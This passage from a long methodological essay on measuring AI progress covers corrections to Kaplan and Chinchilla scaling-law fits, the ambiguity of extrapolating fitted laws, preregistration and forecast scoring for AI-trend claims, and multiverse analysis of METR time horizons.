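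| Change | Exponent, RefinedWeb text | Exponent, OpenWebText2 text | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's method) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the model's last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Lower the learning rate during each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the settings for each model size | 0.50 | 0.52 | 14 to 16 |

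The last layer turns the model's internal state into a prediction. Kaplan's team treated it as part of the embeddings, which understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For many small models, that was longer than the best training run for their compute budget, so they had to train on more data than they needed. The final change is to the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment to its weights. With Kaplan's batches of about half a million tokens, the best runs of small models had only a few hundred adjustments.

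None of these problems showed up as a poor fit. On RefinedWeb, the straight line behind the exponent of 0.84 had an R² (the share of the variation that a fit explains) of 0.999, the highest of the five. The line closely matched the results from Kaplan's method, but that method disadvantaged small models much more than large ones.

The two studies differ partly because they explain different exponents. Kaplan's team got 0.88 from its data, then lowered it to 0.73 with a theoretical correction for its large batches. Porian and colleagues started from 0.88, and Pearce and Song from 0.73. Porian and colleagues think that Pearce and Song missed the warm-up problem. Pearce and Song regard the two sets of findings as complementary, and I think they are right, since both studies found that undercounting the size of small models was a major cause. The relative importance of the warm-up is less certain.

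Porian and colleagues ran experiments about as large as Kaplan's and much smaller than Hoffmann's. They expect each problem to fade as models grow, because the last layer becomes a negligible share of the compute and a fixed warm-up becomes short compared with the training run. Kaplan's exponent was therefore reasonably accurate for small models trained in a particular way, but it became misleading when companies extended it to models more than 100 times larger.

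#### Leaving out the floor

Kaplan and colleagues also fitted loss against compute without a floor, and found that loss fell as compute to the power −0.057. The Chinchilla formula, which has a floor, gives −0.155 or −0.178 for the loss above the floor, depending on whose constants you use. Pearce and Song accounted for most of this difference too. When they simulated Chinchilla data, left out the embeddings, used Kaplan's model sizes and dropped the floor, they got an exponent between −0.066 and −0.069.

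The difference affects extrapolation. If a model has a loss of 2.2, Kaplan's exponent predicts that 100 times more compute would lower it to 1.69, while an exponent of −0.178 with a floor of 1.82 predicts 1.99.

### Refitting the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues published the formula's constants but not a table of the training runs behind them. For the Epoch AI paper *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues extracted the data from one of the original figures. Each point's position showed the model's size and compute, and its colour showed the loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so the team could read each loss only to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 points and dropped five with unusually high losses, all of them large models trained on very little data.

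Refitting the same formula to the remaining 240 points gave different constants. The floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82, β rose from 0.285 to 0.366, and B rose from 411 to 2,085. The exponent became

0.366 / (0.348 + 0.366) = 0.51.

This agrees with the results of Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods, which did not use the formula. The table shows the best model size that the equation gives for each set of constants at Chinchilla's own budget of about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

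| Constants | Exponent | Best model size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded as printed | 0.45 | 32 billion | 93 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.46 | 41 billion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.51 | 73 billion | 18 |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the optimal model under the refitted formula is almost exactly the one DeepMind built. Under the original formula, the optimal model is considerably smaller. Besiroglu and colleagues put that formula's optimum at about 70 tokens per parameter, but they don't specify a compute budget for that ratio.

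Rounding the exponents matters because N and D are so large. The paper printed β as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.2849 in comments in the paper's source file. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, using 0.28 makes the data term about 13% too large. Rounding explains most of the original formula's poor fit to the recovered points.

The rest came from the fitting software, which stopped before reaching the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the software treated further improvements as negligible. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

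Besiroglu and colleagues also chose to drop the five unusual points, but they report results with them included. Including them raises the best ratio to 25.6 tokens per parameter and the standard error of B to about five times B's estimated value. Their main conclusions do not change.

#### An interval fifty times too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80% confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the formula's exponent, which excludes the value of 0.4565 calculated from their own unrounded constants. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 0.05 wide. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would require about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

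Both teams computed their intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the formula to many random resamples of the runs. Early stopping also kept the constants in these refits close to their starting values, so the refits agreed with each other almost perfectly.

Besiroglu and colleagues read losses from colours, which may have added noise to their data. In June 2026, Sun and Xiao's *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* removed most of that doubt, using 115 points extracted from a Chinchilla figure that shows loss on an axis. A vector figure stores the coordinates of each point, so software can read the data far more precisely than a person can by clicking on a picture. Sun and Xiao's exponent was about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, compared with the reported width of 0.001.

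They also found that the narrow interval reappears if each refit starts from the constants of the main fit, a common and innocent way to save time. This is compatible with the lead author's explanation, because in both cases the refits stay close to their starting point.

### Why equal scaling survives

The constants changed a lot, but the practical advice changed much less, because the loss is not very sensitive to the exact split between model size and data. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and Chinchilla's compute budget, a model twice the best size, trained on half the data, reaches a loss that a well-proportioned model could reach with 84% of the compute. Following the original formula and training a 41-billion-parameter model wastes only about 11% of the compute, while copying Gopher's 280 billion parameters wastes nearly half.

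Following either version of the Chinchilla formula would therefore have worked reasonably well, but following Kaplan's advice would have wasted a lot of compute. The exact best size is also hard to measure, because models slightly larger or smaller have nearly the same loss.

Equal scaling also holds despite uncertainty about the sizes of the models. Hoffmann's paper lists the dimensions and parameter counts of 50 models, but Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the standard formula for counting parameters gave counts that differed from every listed one, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. They refitted the law with the listed counts, the standard counts and a third set that nearly matched the listed ones, and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

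They then distorted the parameter counts on purpose. Multiplying every model's count by the same factor changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the ratio stayed constant across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model distorted the fit more, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters in either direction moved α between 0.20 and 0.48. With β held at 0.366, the exponent falls from 0.65 to 0.43 over that range. A 40-million shift is severe, since the smallest model had only 42 million parameters. Leaving out embeddings has a similar but milder effect, because it also removes a larger share of a small model's parameters.

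Other teams have not always found an exponent of exactly 0.5. Porian and colleagues report that DeepSeek got 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed the higher exponent to better data. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek had trained on some of the text more than once. Even at 0.578, data should grow almost as fast as model size, which is far from Kaplan's recommendation.

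The fit is less certain at larger compute budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues found that for runs of 10^26 operations or more, their fit is consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10^26 operations, the best model size could therefore be between about 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters.

Companies also have a reason to depart from the rule deliberately. The rule gives the lowest pretraining loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model is cheaper to run. A company that expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model on far more data than the rule recommends.

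### Many fits, one dataset

Besiroglu and colleagues corrected a mistake, but even a correct fit may be only one of many that match the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much those fits disagree.

Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of 81 to 149 training runs each, from Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3, Apple and an open project called Delphi. They first fitted each set in the standard way, by starting a search from thousands of combinations of constants and keeping the best result. They then looked for other combinations that matched the runs at least as well. Among those, they kept the two combinations that predicted the highest and the lowest loss for a run with 300 times the compute of the largest one in the data.

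Depending on the dataset, the two predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Extrapolating to 300 times the largest run is realistic, since for the Chinchilla data that is 9 × 10^23 operations, about one and a half times what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

The factors are so large partly because loss falls slowly at that scale, so a small difference in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, of which only 0.16 is above the floor. Fourteen times more compute would lower the loss by about 3%, and 146 times more would lower it by just under 5%.

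Much of the ambiguity comes from the loss floor, because a higher floor with a steeper curve can fit the same runs as a lower floor with a shallower curve. The floors in the original and refitted Chinchilla formulas differ by 0.12, which is about three quarters of the loss above the floor at Chinchilla's scale.

#### Poor searches and ambiguous data

Some of the 14- to 146-fold range comes from searches that didn't find the best constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. Searching from more starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 data, a search from 32 starting points found a better fit than one from 3,125.

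Even a perfect search would not remove the ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten artificial runs with 2% random noise and fitted a simpler formula with one input and three constants. Two fits had errors within about 0.1% of each other, but their estimates of the compute needed at 300 times the range of the data differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the data to allow this, so the example shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

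The choice of training runs affects the ambiguity. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and the formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/20^β)/N^β.

Both terms now depend only on N. If α and β are similar, the fit can hardly separate the loss due to model size from the loss due to data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) took formulas fitted to runs near the recommended ratio and tested them on runs with other ratios. The average R² was 0.78 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's. Software trouble also contributed, since in 183 of 900 fits of Kaplan's formula, two of the constants never moved from their starting values. A researcher who wants a law that works for unusual ratios therefore needs to train some models at ratios far from the recommended one.

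How well a formula fits is a poor guide to how well it extrapolates. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas and compares several versions. On one restricted set of runs, two versions had R² values of 0.995 and 0.996. The version with the higher R² had almost four times the error on the runs farthest from the fitted data, although both errors were quite uncertain.

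Testing a fitted law on larger runs is a better check. The Delphi team fitted their law to 81 small runs and held out seven larger ones, of up to 10^23 operations, to test it. They reported that it extrapolates 300-fold. If it does, the forecast is good evidence for their constants, but other constants that fit the 81 small runs equally well could have given a different forecast.

#### Bounding every good fit

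Mlodozeniec and Frei propose replacing the single best fit with a guaranteed range. There are infinitely many combinations of constants to check, so they use branch and bound, which rules out whole regions of combinations at once.

They first rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss for every run in the data. A "box" gives each constant a lower and an upper limit. Within a box, each run's predicted loss is lowest when every constant is at its lower limit and highest when every constant is at its upper limit.

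Suppose the parameter combinations in a box predict losses between 2.6 and 2.9 for a run whose measured loss was 2.5. Each one is off by at least 0.1. Adding up these minimum errors over all the runs gives a minimum error for the box. If that is worse than the error of a fit already found, the method discards the whole box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the process. It stops when no remaining box could beat the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

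The method finds the highest loss that any good fit predicts for a larger run by examining the boxes with the highest predictions first. It discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit and keeps dividing the rest until it reaches one that contains only good fits. A similar search finds the lowest prediction, so the predictions of all good fits lie between these two limits. In the artificial example, fits within 1% of the lowest error predicted losses from 0.12 to 0.24 at 300 times the range of the data.

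The guarantee covers only combinations within the limits the researcher sets at the start, so very narrow limits could exclude good fits. It also assumes that each measured loss is exact, although retraining the same model with a different random seed would give a slightly different loss.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, which can grow exponentially with the number of constants. For the three-constant formula, each limit took less than a minute to compute. For the full Chinchilla formula, the method can certify that a single fit is close to the best, but Mlodozeniec and Frei did not have enough computing power to guarantee a range of predictions at the precision they needed. They found the 14- to 146-fold range with an ordinary search, so the true range is at least that wide.

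## Preregistration for claims about AI progress

Preregistration means fixing the analysis, the prediction or both before the relevant data exist, so that the result can't influence choices such as the trend's start date or which curve to fit. Usually the researcher fills in a form on a website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which stamps it with the date. On the form, the researcher states what they will test and measure, which observations they will leave out and which statistical model they will use. Researchers can still depart from the plan, but readers can compare the plan with the published analysis and see what changed.

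### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Researchers had registered all 25 trials published from 2000 onwards, and none of the 30 earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website where they had to name their main outcome in advance. Of the earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the later ones.

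Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their declared main outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome afterwards, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported a success, depending on how many of those 12 also succeeded on the declared outcome. The drop from 57% would then have almost disappeared.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients was improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. The later trials also more often measured outcomes that are harder to improve. Going by Kaplan and Irvin's list of outcomes, 21 of the 25 later trials counted deaths or events such as heart attacks, compared with 14 of the 30 earlier ones. The rest used measures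 such as weight, blood pressure or artery width. But the change in outcomes can't explain much of the drop, because among the trials that counted deaths or events, seven of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit and only one of the 21 later ones did.

Some psychology journals offer registered reports, for which reviewers judge the study plan and the journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) checked the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of that gap comes from journals publishing failures they would otherwise have rejected, and some from researchers losing the freedom to rescue a failed hypothesis. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt,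 so the format probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

### Attempts in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have a safeguard in testing models on data kept out of training, but they still choose what to predict and how to score it. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas et al., 2023) gives an example from social media. With the same data and type of model, researchers can predict with close to 100% accuracy whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, or explain about 35% of the variation in how many it gets. Few posts reach ten, so a model that always answers "no" is nearly always right.

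Hofman and colleagues propose a two-part form. Before training anything, researchers write down the question, the outcome, the data, the metrics and the baselines they will compare against. Before opening the test data, they describe the finished model, state whether they have already seen it, and list any changes to the first part.

Six PhD students tried the preregistration form on a 90-minute task, predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several treated the form as a list of options they might try. One wanted to register two ways of framing the problem, without a rule for choosing which to report. Others planned to fill in missing values but hadn't decided how. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, half said they would stick to the plan, and half described steps that would have reused the test data. One student pointed out that a determined researcher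 could register a plan and depart from it unnoticed. Six students are too few to show how common these problems are, but a registration with vague entries or unreported changes offers little protection.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had already tried something stricter. At its 2020 workshop, *The pre-registration experiment*, researchers submitted papers without results, and reviewers judged the argument and the experimental design. The conference ran a second workshop in 2021. The proceedings, which Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) edited, include papers on matching three-dimensional scans and choosing the first examples to label for training. The researchers could run all these experiments after registering them, which is rarely possible for someone studying a trend in AI.

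### Registering a rule and registering a prediction

For an AI trend, an analyst can register a rule of analysis, a dated prediction or both. A rule sets out how to get from the data to an answer, whatever the data turn out to be. One rule might be to fit a line with a single bend at a given date through the record-setting models and report the ratio of the slopes on either side. A dated prediction gives the value expected at a given time, such as a best ECI score of 169 at the end of 2026. Forecasters have registered many predictions about AI, but registered rules for trend analysis are much harder to find.

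Most data on AI progress are already public. A psychologist can register a plan and then recruit participants, but anyone who registers a plan for analysing METR's chart has probably been looking at that chart for more than a year. On Hofman and colleagues' form, researchers state whether they have seen the test data, and an honest trend analyst would nearly always have to say yes. In their trial, Hofman and colleagues gave the students data with the outcomes shuffled, so that the students could study each variable without learning what predicted the outcome. A trend analyst can similarly practise on simulated trends, but will still know the real one. The best remedy is to test the plan only on models released after registration.

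Tasks and models also change between analyses. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included a switch to version 1.1 of METR's task suite, results for three new models, and the forecasters' revised estimates. If a rule had fixed the task-suite version, readers could have seen how much of the change came from the new models alone.

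The person who analyses a trend may also decide which models to test. Evaluators can't afford to test every model, and one who has seen early results can choose whether to pay for another. Epoch AI's account of how a 2025 forecasting survey turned out contains a mild example. One question was about the best score on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning problems. The published answer came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

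### Dated predictions and their scores

AI Digest ran that survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and 421 people responded, according to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). The table comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
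| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered late had an easier question. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the forecast's error on that benchmark.

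The forecasters' biggest miss was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion. Applying the forecasters' 3.4-fold growth to that figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated starting point explains roughly 40% of the miss.

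Cotra, who came third in the survey, published forecasts for the end of 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in January of that year. Her median for METR's longest horizon was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th was about 40. Her ECI forecast of 169 equaled the record at the time, 154, plus another year of growth at the recent rate. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, she guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR reported 27 hours in November, close to her first forecast and far below her second, but it had changed its tasks by then. In January, Cotra had expected this change and decided not to worry about it, so she had no rule for comparing forecasts made on the old tasks with results from the new ones.

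The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's longest 80% horizon at the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

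The experts' median implies a doubling time of about 216 days, close to METR's original long-run figure, so the panel seems to have extended that older, slower trend. The 131-day trend would have given 5.8 hours, within the rough range of five to seven hours that METR's November result suggests.

The institute's earlier contest, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Across four questions about AI, including scores on well-known tests and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* also reports that, over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the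 current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend either. Anyone who registers a forecast about AI should therefore also register the trend line's prediction.

Loose wording can spoil a forecast even when it has a date. One LEAP question asked what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The institute then reported the average answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. These are different quantities, since a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" is not giving rapid progress a 23% chance. After readers complained, the institute revised its report and the post that launched the panel, *Introducing LEAP*.

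Grading predictions also leaves room for choice. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 67% if they count in full. Similarly, the AI 2027 scenario's forecast of time horizons looked right or wrong depending on which of two graphs the grader used.

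### A registration for "the pace of progress has doubled"

METR's time horizon, the obvious measure for this claim, would probably become unusable within the year. If the longest horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to about 270 in twelve months. At twice that pace it would reach about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work, and nobody has a set of timed tasks that long. The registration below therefore uses the ECI, which covers many benchmarks and many companies' models. An analyst could file the registration as written.

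| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In 2027 the frontier of public AI models advanced at least twice as fast as in 2025 and 2026. |
| Filing | Public from the day of filing, 15 December 2026. |
| Data already seen | All ECI scores published by that date. |
| Measure and version | The ECI, with the benchmarks, software and settings of 15 December 2026, including the value that replaces scores of 100%. |
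| Frontier rule | Any company's public model counts if it has scores on at least four of those benchmarks and had the highest ECI of any model on the day of its release. If no model sets a record after 30 September 2027, the standing record counts again on 31 December 2027. |
| Reference period | 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2026. |
| Breakpoint | 1 January 2027. |
| Curve | Two straight lines in ECI points that meet at the breakpoint, fitted by least squares. The result is the slope ratio. |
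| Interval | 95%, from 10,000 repeats. Each repeat redraws every score within its published uncertainty, applies the frontier rule again and resamples the record-setting models within each period. |
| Yes | The interval reaches 2 or more, and its lower end is above 1.5. |
| No | The whole interval is below 2. |
| Undecided | Any other result, or fewer than five record-setting models in either period. |
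| Date of analysis | 1 March 2028, for models released by 31 December 2027. |
| If undecided | One repeat on 1 March 2029, with models released by 31 December 2028. No further repeats. |
| If benchmarks saturate | This rule applies once the best model scores 95% or more on over half of the benchmarks it has taken. The analyst then uses the ECI version current on the date of analysis, refitted to all models from both periods. If the two versions give different verdicts for the months before saturation, the answer is undecided. |
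| If Epoch AI revises the index | Corrections to individual scores count. Changes to the method or the list of benchmarks do not, but the analyst reports the result with them as well. |
| Prediction | No 60%, undecided 25%, yes 15%. |

The analyst has seen the reference period but no models from 2027, so the data can't influence the breakpoint. The choice of reference period is still disputable. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt put METR's doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. By these figures, the 2025 pace was 1.4 times the 2024 pace or 1.6 times the historical one. Two full calendar years are a reasonable choice because they follow the speed-up of 2024, but a registration for Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress would need an earlier period, from before AI contributed much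 to research. A reader who thinks the period favours one answer can object before anybody knows the result.

The interval must reach 2 so that a clear but smaller speed-up doesn't count as a doubling. An interval of 1.6 to 1.8, for example, gives "no". If the interval is symmetric, "yes" requires an estimate above 1.75, which also guards against mistaking a one-off jump for a doubling. If scores otherwise rose a steady 15 points a year, a 6-point jump at the start of 2027 would give a slope ratio of at most about 1.6 with a year of evenly spaced models.

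How often the rule reaches a verdict depends on how precise the estimate is. METR's interval for the slope ratio at Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8, a width of 1.3. The table shows the chance of each verdict for an interval of that width and for an interval half as wide, assuming normally distributed errors.

| True slope ratio | Width of the interval | Yes | Undecided | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
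| 1.0 | 1.3 | 0% | 15% | 85% |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | Under 3% | 65% | 33% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 33% | 65% | Under 3% |
| 1.0 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | Under 3% | 12% | 85% |
| 2.0 | 0.65 | 85% | 12% | Under 3% |

With METR's precision, the rule would usually fail to detect a real doubling in its first year. METR's result would count as undecided because the lower end of its range is exactly 1.5. Waiting helps more than testing extra models. If companies keep setting records at the same rate, a period twice as long cuts the uncertainty in the slope by almost two thirds, while twice as many models in the same period cut it by less than a third.

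The preregistration fixes a single repeat of the test, in 2029. Simmons and colleagues showed that adding participants after a failed test raises the rate of false positives, and so does a second look at the ECI. Under this rule, the chance of a false "yes" when the true ratio is 1.5 stays at or below 5%.

The prediction in the last row is separate from the rule, and its percentages are only an illustration. To score it, the analyst subtracts 1 from the probability given to the outcome that happened, leaves the other two as they are, squares all three numbers and adds them up. A lower score is better. If the answer is "no", the score is 0.16 + 0.06 + 0.02, or about 0.25. If it is "yes", the score is about 1.15. Somebody who gave each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.67 whatever the answer.

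### Objections

One of Hofman and colleagues' students worried that registering a plan would limit creativity. Another liked the idea but worried that it would have ruled out an earlier project that had led to useful insights about language models, then realised that the project was exploratory and so had nothing to register. An analyst can still try fifty curves on the ECI, as long as the registered one determines the conclusion. Exploration is also unusually easy for AI trends, because years of public scores are available. It makes sense to explore the old scores freely, register whatever looks interesting, and test it on models that don't exist yet.

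The worry that registration freezes bad methods is more serious. Someone who had registered METR's software in January 2026 would have locked in the regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March. In Hofman and colleagues' trial, one student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values but kept the registered one because of the protocol. The student could have switched, because the second part of the form has a space for changes made before the test. An analyst of AI trends can also amend a plan openly until the first new model comes out. After that, the analyst should report both the registered result and the result from the improved method. If the two conflict, readers will know that the conclusion depends on the method.

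Enforcement is weaker in AI than in medicine, where many major journals began requiring registration for publication soon after 2001. AI trend charts mostly appear in blog posts and company reports, which no journal has to approve, but outsiders can still check whether a result followed its plan. Hofman and colleagues suggest saving the form in the project's public code repository, which records the date of every change. Outside researchers already reanalyze METR's chart, and they could compare a plan with its result in minutes. The plan needs to be public immediately because someone who files several private plans can later reveal only the one that worked.

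It also helps if forecasters don't grade their own predictions. When the AI Futures Project's staff entered the 2025 survey, Eli Lifland kept his name off the leaderboard because he was deciding how to resolve the questions, as he explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Registration would be most useful where outsiders can't see the data. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't rerun such an analysis, so they can't check whether another reasonable choice would have changed the answer. METR and Anthropic could publish the rule for analyzing the evidence before the next assessment without revealing anything confidential, and METR could then report the verdict and any departure from the rule. Readers would still have to trust METR's numbers, but they would know that nobody had chosen the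 analysis after seeing the numbers.

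## Multiverse analysis of AI trends

Registering a plan stops the result from influencing the analyst's choices, but the plan still contains only one set of choices. Someone who registers a trend line starting in 2023 won't learn what a line starting in 2019 would have shown. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible specification and reports all the results, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on which one the analyst chose.

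Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis for psychology and argued that researchers who preregister still need it, because a choice made before seeing the data can be just as arbitrary as one made afterward. An analyst can combine the two methods by preregistering a list of specifications instead of one.

### How the method works

The analyst lists every choice between the raw data and the result, along with the reasonable options for each. They then run the analysis with every combination of options that doesn't contradict itself, and look at how much the results vary and which choices cause the variation.

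Steegen et al. demonstrated this on two published studies of whether women's religious and political attitudes change over the menstrual cycle. In the first study, of 275 women, the researchers reported that fertile days made single women less religious and women in relationships more religious (p = 0.012). They had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate the date of a woman's next period, whom to count as single, and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates. Steegen et al. took most of the alternative choices from the same researchers' other papers, which had used four other definitions of high- and low-fertility days.

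This gave 180 combinations, or 120 after removing the inconsistent ones. Only seven of the 120 produced a significant result, hardly more than the six expected at a 5% threshold if there were no effect.

The second study, of 502 women, was more ambiguous. Between 42% and 57% of its 210 combinations gave significant results for religiosity, social attitudes, voting and donations. The results for social attitudes depended largely on how Steegen et al. classified women who chose one badly worded answer, "dating or involved with only one partner". Nearly every combination gave a significant result when they counted these women as single, and none did when they counted them as in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed this choice and cut the combinations from 120 to 40 in the first study and from 210 to 70 in the second. Steegen et al. call this "deflating" the multiverse, and think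 it is the most useful response to an ambiguous result.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom", developed a closely related method in *Specification Curve* (2015). They keep only specifications that are justified in theory, statistically valid and not redundant, then plot the results from lowest to highest. Marks below the curve show which options each specification used, so readers can see that an option pushes the result up if it appears mostly at the high end.

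They also test the curve as a whole by creating many artificial datasets in which the effect is absent, running every specification on each one, and counting how often chance produces a curve as strong as the real one. *Specification Curve Analysis*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of research methods, lists this test and the style of plot as the main differences from Steegen's method.

For AI trends, "no effect" usually means a steady pace of progress. To test whether progress sped up, an analyst could simulate steady trends for the same models and release dates, run every specification on each simulated dataset, and count how often the median slope ratio is at least as high as the real one. The simulation matters because the specifications share most of their data, so agreement among 500 of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 500 independent studies.

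### Sixteen horizons for Claude Opus 4.6

In a March 2026 note about its regularisation mistake, METR tried many alternatives to its usual method. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon of any model. Few of METR's tasks were hard enough to show where that model starts to fail, so assumptions influenced its horizon more than any other model's.

METR fitted about a dozen curves relating task length to success. Some kept the usual S-curve but capped the chance of success at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on an easy task would distort the fit less. Others had thicker tails, or averaged the results on tasks of similar length instead of using a formula. The 50% horizon varied about 1.5-fold across these methods and the 80% horizon about 2-fold. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. These two shifts are partly the same finding,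 because two parameters per model are too few to estimate the two horizons separately, as METR had explained in January.

METR also tried leaving out the 34 of its 228 tasks that anyone can read online, including all five from RE-Bench, its AI research collection. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's result almost entirely because of RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. All four involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at, so excluding the public tasks also removes a type of work. METR suspects that the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. Memorisation could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any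 of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

The human times are another source of error. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be too long, for the same reason that the largest estimates of training compute tend to be too high, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

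To estimate how much noise in the times affects the horizons, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase.

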